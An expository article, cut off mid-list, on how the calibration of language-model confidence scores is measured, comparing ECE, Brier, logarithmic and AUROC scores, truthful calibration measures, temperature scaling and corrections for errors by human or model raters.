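# How the calibration of language model probabilities is scored: against outcomes or against raters' agreement

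## What a language model's probability can be checked against

Language models make mistakes, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones. One remedy is to attach a probability to each answer, so that a reader or another program can pick out the ones to check. These probabilities help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% turn out to be right.

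Measuring calibration requires a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each answer (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). The confidence score is the probability a model gives that its answer is correct or that an event will happen, however one obtains it. The correctness judgment is a label, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The calculation is the same wherever the label came from, so readers need to know who or what assigned the labels to understand what "well calibrated" means.

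### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of a probability is the model's own computation. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, the letter of an option, and the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), a study of 16 African languages and English, rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one. It asked the model each question once for every rotation of the options, so that any preference for a position averaged out.

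Most answers are longer than a letter. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one computed given the question and the tokens before it. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. None of these exceeds 1, so each extra token lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9, a five-token answer 0.59 and a ten-token answer 0.35, though the model may be just as sure of the fact in each case.

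Alternative wordings also lower an answer's probability. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare this to adding an option to a multiple-choice test that is a synonym of an existing one. A sensible model would give the two equal probability, so each would look less likely than the single option did before. Free text allows many such synonyms. A common correction for length takes the T-th root of the product, which brings all three answers above back to 0.9. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls this an ad hoc solution. The corrected number is no longer the probability of the sequence or of anything else in particular, and it still doesn't account for synonyms. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cites work in which length-normalised scores still often failed to match human judgements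 of correctness.

Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping every answer and its label fixed and changing only the preceding text. The mean length-normalised token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. After the bare question, the score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so the models looked mostly underconfident. After the original prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20, so they looked overconfident.

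Confidence can also be measured without token probabilities, by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of the capital of France, where "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris all count as one answer. If seven samples in ten mean Paris, the confidence in Paris is 0.7. They used a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, so the confidence already depends on a judgement about which replies mean the same thing. Ten to twenty samples are enough for a stable estimate, according to *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images. The sampling needs some randomness because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a model set to always pick the most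 likely token will give the same reply every time, and its confidence will be 1 on every question.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes in its reply when asked, as a number or in words. It works on commercial models whose owners do not expose token probabilities, which is why *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 15 of them. Each model had to give one of four answer letters and a confidence from 0 to 100. The benchmark scored refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25%, because dropping them would have favored the models that refuse hard questions most often. A hybrid method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true, then compares the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

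*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives evidence that a model's stated confidence is not just its token probability put into words. In its experiments, disturbing the model's internal activity at the position that produces the first token of the answer did not detectably change stated confidence, while the same disturbance at a different position changed it substantially.

Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give different results for the same model. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality. They compared the methods by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the error was 0.180 with length-normalised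 token probabilities, 0.459 with stated confidence and 0.597 with P(True). On hard ten-option exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found mean stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability for the same items. The size of the disagreement varies with the material, so no fixed correction would convert one measure into the other. On exam questions in African languages, Grimbly measured an error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while the two errors were essentially equal in English.

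### Outcomes, verdicts and vote shares

A model's probability can be checked against different kinds of label. One kind is an outcome, the fact that determines whether an answer or forecast was right, whatever any rater thinks of it. For example, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared models' probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win with the match results. In programming, the outcome can be whether a piece of code passes a unit test, which runs the code and checks that it does what it should.

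In mathematics, a model's probability can be checked against an outcome even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, estimate its chance of settling each one, and then try. Solutions had to pass Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People still had to decide which problems counted. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, three had no clear true-or-false statement, and in two more the model's answer exploited a condition missing from the researchers' wording. Without those 13, the model solved 9 of 87 problems, against a mean confidence of 0.617. With them, the count was 13 of 100. The model was badly overconfident either way. Lean also checks only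 the proof of the formal statement, and the team relied on language models to judge whether that statement matched the original conjecture.

For ordinary factual questions, researchers usually determine the outcome from an answer key, a list of reference answers fixed before anyone tests the model. People write these keys and sometimes make errors. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* how OpenAI made the key for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One trainer wrote a question and its answer and linked a supporting web page. A second trainer answered without seeing the first one's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two websites. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of the questions as a check. From the mismatches, the team estimated that about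 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous, sources conflicted or more than one answer was correct. For instance, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

If a key is itself something that two or three people agreed on, one may wonder why it deserves to stand for the outcome at all. The reason is what those people were looking at. They settled the answer from sources, before the reply under test existed, so nothing in that reply can change the label: a confident tone or a plausible wrong derivation has no effect. The key's mistakes are real, but they do not favour answers that read well. (SimpleQA's trainers did look at model replies while writing questions, and kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI replies got wrong. That made the questions harder, while the reference answers still had to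 rest on sources.)

A verdict is a human's or a model's judgement that an answer is right or wrong, used as a label in place of the outcome. The judge reads the answer before giving the verdict. A judge who doesn't know the subject has little else to go on, so the answer's persuasiveness can affect the label.

A key and a verdict are harder to tell apart with free text, because even a good key needs some procedure, called a correctness function, to decide whether a sentence matches the reference answer. SimpleQA uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and gives it both the reply and the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. A judge given the reference answer mostly compares two strings, so its labels stay close to the key. Without the reference answer, the judge must evaluate the claim itself, which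 makes its label fully a verdict. The choice of a mechanical rule also affects the labels. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient text-matching rule with exact match, average accuracy fell by 0.106 although no answer had changed.

Some questions have no answer key. Careful raters may disagree about whether a remark is polite or which animal a small pixelated picture shows. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two ways to use their votes. One is to take the majority label as the "ground truth" and discard the dissent. The other is to use each label's vote share, the fraction of raters who chose it, as the target, so a label chosen by six raters in ten has a target of 0.6. The study of politeness and formality by Wang and colleagues also relies on human annotation, but in the form of numerical scores. It counted a model's rating as correct when it fell within a set distance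 of the human score, for example 10 points on a 100-point scale. "Accuracy" in such a study means closeness to the annotators' scores, and there may be no correct answer beyond those scores.

### What calibration means

Calibration is the match between probabilities and the frequency of the labelled event among cases given that probability. As a formula, a model is calibrated when, for every value p,

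P(label = 1 | confidence = p) = p

A model that makes ten predictions at a probability of 0.7 is calibrated at that level if seven are right and overconfident if only four are. When several raters have labeled each item, one can also compare the model's probability for a single item with the share of raters who chose that label. This is a stricter test, and researchers disagree about whether a classifier's probabilities should have to pass it.

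The calibration formula describes a set of cases. A single answer given a probability of 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither result shows that 0.8 was a bad estimate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which 30% of its answers are wrong.

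A model's calibration can therefore change when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) reports a model with an ECE of only 0.02 on five exam subjects pooled together. The error was higher on each subject separately, and 250% higher on virology, the worst of the five. Pooling the subjects had let overconfidence in some cancel underconfidence in others.

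The difficulty of the questions also affects how overconfident a model appears. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models whose stated confidence averaged 88%, while they answered 79% of questions correctly. Most of the models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, and much of the overconfidence came from harder material such as law-school logic puzzles. To vary only difficulty, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death within a given margin and computed the true chance of success from US life tables. At the narrowest margin, one year either way, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. A benchmark that keeps only questions some model got wrong, as SimpleQA did, will therefore tend to make similar models look more overconfident than they would on a random sample of questions.

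Changing the labels can change the result just as much, even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer a probability of 0.8. The answer key marks six of them right. A grader without the key passes eight, those six and two of the four wrong answers, because those two are well written.

| Answers | Confidence | Answer key | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
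| 1 to 6 | 0.8 | right | pass |
| 7 and 8 | 0.8 | wrong | pass |
| 9 and 10 | 0.8 | wrong | fail |
| Share labelled right | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The model gave each of its ten answers a probability of 0.8, and the grader passed eight of them, so the model is perfectly calibrated against the grader. Only six answers are correct according to the answer key, which makes the model overconfident by 0.2. Someone who acts on all ten answers expecting two to be wrong will act on four wrong answers.

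## What the scores reward when the outcome is known

A grader who passes two well-written wrong answers in ten can make an overconfident model look calibrated. But even when every label is the true outcome, so that 1 always means the answer was right or the event happened, the usual scores can rank two forecasters differently.

Suppose the answer to 120 of 200 yes-or-no questions is yes. Forecaster A gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 every time. Forecaster B gives it 0.9 on 100 of the questions, of which 95 come out yes, and 0.3 on the other 100, of which 25 do. Only B's forecasts distinguish the questions that are more likely to come out yes from the rest.

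| Score | Best value | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score | 0 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

By ECE, A is the better forecaster. By the other three scores it is B, and by a wide margin.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width. Each bin has a mean confidence and an accuracy, which is the share of its labels that are 1. ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the share of cases in it:

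ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

B's forecasts fall into two bins with half the questions each, so B's ECE is 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.25 − 0.30| = 0.05. All of A's forecasts fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so A's ECE is zero.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may involve few answers or many. For high-risk uses, they also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

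Anyone who knows that about 60% of such questions come out yes can get A's perfect ECE without reading a single question. ECE does not measure whether the forecasts distinguish one question from another.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Weather forecasters ran into the problem of bad scores long before machine learning did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a forecaster may find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and may then predict something other than what he expects. Brier's remedy, for forecasts that take the form of probabilities, was a score that leaves nothing to gain from this. For a yes-or-no event it is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the label y:

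Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

Zero is perfect, and saying 0.5 every time gives 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the squares for "no rain" as well as for "rain", so its values are twice as large.)

The proof that misreporting doesn't pay is short. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the probability the forecaster reports. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The expected score is therefore

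q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the unpredictability of the event. The other term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report gets the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

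Some sensible-looking scores fail this test. Replacing the square with the plain distance |p − y| makes the expected score q + p(1 − 2q). When the true probability q is 0.6, this equals 0.6 − 0.2p, which falls as p rises. Since lower scores are better, the best report is 1, or certainty, instead of 0.6.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Machine-learning researchers also call it log loss or cross-entropy, and developers minimise it when they train a language model to predict text. The slope of its expected value is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q.

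The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total and 4.6 to the logarithmic one. At 0.9999 it adds 1.0 and 9.2, and at exactly 1 the logarithmic score is infinite. This is a problem for stated confidence, because a model can write "100%", and one wrong answer at that confidence makes the average logarithmic score infinite unless the researcher caps the probabilities first.

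There are infinitely many proper scores. McCarthy described their general form in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version with a simple geometric interpretation. Any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1 defines a proper score. When the forecaster reports p, the score is the height of the curve's tangent at p, measured at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected score is the tangent's height at q. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, and the tangent at q touches the curve at q, so reporting q gives the highest expected score. The curve −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

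One way to choose among them is to look at the decisions the probabilities will be used for. Suppose a user acts on "yes" whenever its probability exceeds a threshold t. Acting when the answer is no brings a loss of t, and failing to act when it is yes brings a loss of 1 − t, so t is the break-even point. At a threshold of 0.8, a user who follows A never acts and misses 120 chances, for a loss of 120 × 0.2 = 24. A user who follows B acts 100 times, is wrong five times and misses 25 chances, for a loss of 5 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 9. At a threshold of 0.2, both users act every time and lose 16, so B's extra information doesn't reduce the loss.

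If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss is (1 − p)²/2 when the event happens and p²/2 when it doesn't, which is half the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts far more weight on users who need near-certainty before they act, or before they decline to. Gneiting and Raftery trace this interpretation to Schervish's 1989 work.

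### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A single Brier score mixes calibration with knowledge of the individual questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. Group together the forecasts that share a probability. Let pₖ be the probability in group k, oₖ the observed frequency of the event there, wₖ the group's share of all cases, and o the overall frequency. Then

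Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

The algebra repeats the proof above, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. Within a group the mean squared error is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaged over the groups, the first part is the reliability term. The second part averages to o(1 − o) minus the spread of the group frequencies around o, and that spread is the resolution. (If the groups are bins that mix different probabilities, the three terms no longer add up exactly.)

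For A the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. For B it is 0.0025 − 0.1225 + 0.24 = 0.12. B's miscalibration adds 0.0025 to the sum, and its ability to tell the questions apart subtracts 49 times as much. ECE measures only the miscalibration, with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster gives a probability near 0 or 1.

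The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from different question sets are hard to compare. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) scored models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, a constant forecast equal to the share of yes outcomes had a Brier score of 0.216. This is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, though it requires no knowledge of any individual question. The small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast of the yes share.

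A skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the constant forecast, here 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the score they are based on is proper. But Murphy showed that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. In the example, "yes" and "no" questions replace correct and incorrect answers, and they form 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. B gave the "yes" question the higher probability in 7,125 pairs and tied in 2,350, so its AUROC is (7,125 + 2,350 / 2) / 9,600 = 0.86. A tied on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

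AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's AUROC stays the same if all its confidences are inflated by the same amount. If B's confidences had been 0.09 and 0.03 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.86, but its Brier score would be 0.51, about twice as bad as a coin flip. AUROC is therefore adequate for someone who only wants to send the least certain tenth of the answers to a human checker, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an answer clears a threshold of 0.8.

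### Bins and small samples

A and B used only one or two values each, so the choice of bins made no difference to their ECE. Models usually produce many different values, and the choice can then change the score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.82, of which 92 are right, and another 100 a confidence of 0.98, of which 88 are right. With five equal bins, all 200 answers land in the top one, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so ECE is 0. With ten bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.10. The model was underconfident in one group and overconfident in the other, and these errors cancelled when both groups shared a bin.

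Splitting a bin can therefore raise ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine classified pictures in five bins. For the same pictures, ECE is 0.049 with one bin and 0.176 with ten.

Part of the rise in ECE with more bins is noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a probability of 0.8. On average 16 will be right, but a given sample may have 14 or 18, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.07. With 2,000 such answers it is about 0.007. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, a bin with higher accuracy than expected can't offset one with lower accuracy, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE above zero. This bias grows as the number of cases in each bin falls, so more bins are not always better.

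Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that with n cases spread over m bins, the sampling error grows like √(m/n). They also compared results for 5 and 2,000 bins, using image classifiers that they had trained on different amounts of data. With one of these settings, the classifiers that predicted better had lower calibration error, and with the other the trend reversed. The contrast between the settings is extreme, but earlier studies had also found that the number of bins can change which of two models looks better calibrated. According to work that Pavlovic cites, bins that hold equal numbers of cases have less bias than bins of equal width, although some researchers still found that they ranked models inconsistently.

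### Measures that avoid fixed bins

Even without bins, a tiny change in a model's probabilities can change ECE sharply. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes two equally common cases, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, both probabilities are slightly closer to the correct labels, but ECE jumps to 0.49 because each value is now compared with its own observed frequency, 0 or 1. With bins, ECE stays at 0 if the number of bins is odd, because both values fall in the middle bin, but rises to 0.49 if the number is even, because a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them.

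Błasiok and colleagues propose starting instead from the distance from calibration, which is the average amount by which a model's predictions would have to move to reach the closest perfectly calibrated set. In the two-case example the distance is 0.01, because moving both predictions back to 0.5 restores calibration. Small changes in the predictions now produce only small changes in the measure.

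*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that finding the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, which means most computer scientists doubt that an efficient method exists, but it also gives efficient approximations. Estimating the distance from data can require a sample that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which rules it out for free text.

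Smooth calibration error is a practical stand-in for the distance from calibration. It multiplies each miss, y − p, by a weight between −1 and 1 and averages the results. The weight may depend on p, but the weights for two predictions may differ by no more than the predictions do. The error is the largest average that any such weighting can produce. For the values 0.49 and 0.51, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, so the error is 0.5 × 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.005. Up to constant factors, smooth calibration error is never larger than the distance from calibration and never smaller than its square. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that people who want to keep their bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result, which turns binned ECE into an upper bound on the distance.

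### Whether a calibration measure rewards honest reports

These replacements repair the jumps in ECE, but they still put A ahead of B. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast in any list with the list's average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE, its binned versions, smooth calibration error and the distance from calibration. B's forecasts average 0.6, so averaging them turns B into A.

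*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error, or nearly the lowest, by reporting them. The paper studies forecasts made one at a time, with each outcome known before the next forecast, and gives a simple way to cheat. Events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the coin, then says 0.5 again for the second event if the coin came up 1, or for the third if it came up 0. Either way, exactly half of the events with a forecast of 0.5 occur.

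Over 100 blocks, the cheat has an ECE of exactly 0. The honest forecaster's coins will rarely split exactly 50 to 50, so its expected ECE is about 0.013. The Brier score ranks them correctly, with a better score of 0.083 for the honest forecaster and 0.167 for the cheat.

The Brier score is good for comparing forecasters, but it isn't a measure of calibration, because it doesn't go to zero for a calibrated forecaster of unpredictable events. Even the best possible forecaster of coin flips gets 0.25. Haghtalab and colleagues found none that was close to truthful among the measures that do go to zero. The measures that fell short include U-calibration error, which concerns the losses of people who act on the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) studies the problem for measures of that kind.

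Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster doesn't know which past misses will count and so gains little by balancing them. Honest reporting then comes within a constant factor of the best achievable error. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown, in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, that when outcomes arrive one by one, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can be exactly truthful. This is because honest forecasts will occasionally look badly miscalibrated by chance, and a false report can then make the record look better. But they also construct measures for which the possible gain from false reports is exponentially small in the number of events.

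Most tests of language models score a whole batch of answers at once, which makes an exactly truthful measure possible. The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose splits the forecasts in two at a random point between 0 and 1, adds up forecast minus outcome on each side, squares the two sums and divides by the square of the number of forecasts. The error is the average over all split points. On the 200 questions it is 0 for A and 0.00075 for B. A scores better even on this measure because A's one number matches the overall frequency, while both of B's are slightly off.

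Lu and colleagues prove that when both forecasters are calibrated, a truthful measure never gives the better-informed one the higher expected error. For example, if B said 0.95 and 0.25, B's expected error on 200 fresh questions of the same kind would be about 0.0006, compared with 0.0012 for A.

All of this assumes that the forecaster cannot choose the event. A language model usually can, because it picks an answer and then gives its confidence in that answer. Lu and colleagues show that this breaks truthfulness, and they restore it with a small penalty for wrong answers. The Brier score has the same problem. If a model's best answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and it reports that confidence honestly, its expected score is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score of 0. A Brier score for a model's confidence in its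 own answers should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy.

### Recalibration by temperature scaling

B's miscalibration is easy to repair afterwards, usually with temperature scaling. A classifier or language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect, so the method also works when only the probabilities are available.

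A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. Temperatures above 1 bring the options' probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 move them further apart. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

T is the value that gives the best logarithmic score on a set of labelled examples that the model did not train on. For simplicity, T is fitted here on the 200 questions themselves. The best T for B is about 0.76, which moves 0.9 to 0.948 and 0.3 to 0.246. ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.003, but the Brier score falls only from 0.12 to 0.1175, and AUROC stays at 0.86. For A the best T is 1, which changes nothing, and no other temperature could add the resolution that A lacks.

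Guo and colleagues made the method popular for neural networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, it cut the ECE of one large network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a collection of news articles, it cut the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of examples.

They also suggest why the networks needed correction. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its logarithmic score on them only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for those pictures got worse, as measured by the logarithmic score. Mattei and Loureiro caution that later theoretical work suggests a more complicated explanation.

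Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, T, so it makes a model more confident everywhere or less confident everywhere. It can't correct a model that is overconfident about virology and underconfident about other subjects. It also assumes that new questions resemble the ones used for fitting. If the model gets every example in a small fitting set right, the best T is zero, and every later answer gets a confidence of 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by keeping T at 1 or above, although that would also have ruled out the correction that B needed. The method fits T to whatever labels the examples carry, even if they are a grader's verdicts and not outcomes.

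## What the same scores reward when a rater or a crowd stands in for the outcome

The proof that honest reporting gets the best Brier score holds wherever the label comes from. The best report is always q, the probability that the label is 1. This is the chance that the answer is right if the label records the outcome, but if a rater supplies the label, it is the chance that the rater approves the answer, so a model scores best by predicting the rater.

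Suppose a rater passes wrong answers with probability a and right ones with probability b. An answer that is right with probability m then passes with probability

q = a(1 − m) + bm = a + (b − a)m

Suppose a rater accepts 95% of right answers (b = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (a = 0.3). An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right then has a 0.69 chance of being accepted. Scored against the rater's verdicts, a model that correctly reports 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.222, while a model that reports 0.69 has a better score of 0.214. Scored against outcomes, reporting 0.6 is better, with an expected score of 0.240 compared with 0.248 for reporting 0.69. On a reliability diagram drawn from the verdicts, the first model's answers at 0.6 lie 0.09 above the diagonal, so the model looks underconfident.

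The size and direction of the bias depend on m. The best report is 0.3 for an answer that is certainly wrong and 0.95 for one that is certainly right. The bias disappears at m = 0.857, where a + (b − a)m equals m. An honest model looks underconfident below that point and slightly overconfident above it. The same holds for the logarithmic score and every other proper score.

The rater's errors distort ranking less. If its error rates are the same at every level of confidence, scoring against its verdicts moves AUROC closer to 0.5 but never past it. The distance from 0.5 is multiplied by the share of right answers among those the rater passes minus the share among those it fails. With 60% of answers right, this rater's factor is 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73. Forecaster B from the 200-question example would drop from 0.86 to 0.77, still well above forecaster A's 0.5.

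### Why more labels need not help

Collecting more verdicts only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. With a million answers at 0.6, the pass rate settles on 0.69.

Averaging the verdicts of several raters with the same error rates doesn't change this either, because the average still has an expected value of 0.69. A majority vote does somewhat better. If three such raters err independently, the majority passes 21.6% of wrong answers and 99.3% of right ones, so the target for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right is 0.68. With eleven raters, the target is 0.63.

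Independence is a strong assumption, though. If three in ten wrong answers fool every rater because they are well written, a panel of any size passes 30% of wrong answers. Even if raters err independently, when each wrong answer fools a rater with probability 0.6, a majority of three passes 65% of them, so voting makes the labels worse.

Hanada and Futami prove a general version of this in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026). For any fixed rule for combining verdicts, the target is c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)m, where c₀ is the rule's average result for wrong answers and c₁ is its average result for right ones. The target equals m for every value of m only if c₀ is 0 and c₁ is 1, which for a majority vote means that the panel never makes a mistake.

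### Correcting for the raters' errors

If a researcher knows a and b, the bias is easy to undo. Let A be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Hanada and Futami replace each verdict with a corrected label:

corrected label = (A − a) / (b − a)

For the rater above, a pass becomes 1.08 and a fail becomes −0.46. These labels don't make sense for a single answer, but they are correct on average. A right answer passes 95% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.95 × 1.08 − 0.05 × 0.46 = 1. For a wrong answer, the average is 0.3 × 1.08 − 0.7 × 0.46 = 0. The mean corrected label in a bin therefore estimates the share of answers that are truly right, and using it in the usual ECE calculation gives the noise-corrected ECE.

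The correction makes estimates less precise because corrected labels vary more than true outcomes. At m = 0.6, a researcher needs about twice as many corrected labels from this rater as true outcomes to estimate a bin's accuracy equally well. With a rater who passes 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the researcher would need more than 90 times as many.

Usually nobody knows a and b. A pass rate of 69% from one rater could mean a strict rater and a good model, or a lenient rater and a poor one. With three raters, the pattern of agreement can distinguish these cases. Suppose all three have the error rates above and 60% of the answers are right. Each rater then passes 69% of the answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, any two raters would both pass 0.69² = 47.6% of the answers, but the actual figure is 57.8%. Provided that the raters make their mistakes independently, the excess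 arises only because right answers are more likely to pass with every rater. It equals (b − a)² × s(1 − s), where s is the share of right answers. All three raters pass 52.5% of the answers. The pass rates for one, two and three raters give three equations, which are enough to find a, b and s.

Real raters differ from one another, so three raters leave seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of right answers. There are also seven independent frequencies, because three raters can produce eight patterns of pass and fail, and the frequencies must sum to one. The equations have two solutions, which differ only in swapping right and wrong answers. In the swapped version of the example, 40% of the answers are right, and the raters pass 95% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that a particular rater passes right answers more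 often than wrong ones. Dawid and Skene published the underlying model in 1979.

Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Hanada and Futami therefore divide the cases into a low-confidence and a high-confidence group and count the patterns in each. This gives six frequencies and adds only one unknown, a second share of right answers. The method works only if the two shares differ.

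All this rests on strong assumptions:

- For the correction itself, a rater's error rates must not vary with the model's confidence, once one knows whether the answer is right.
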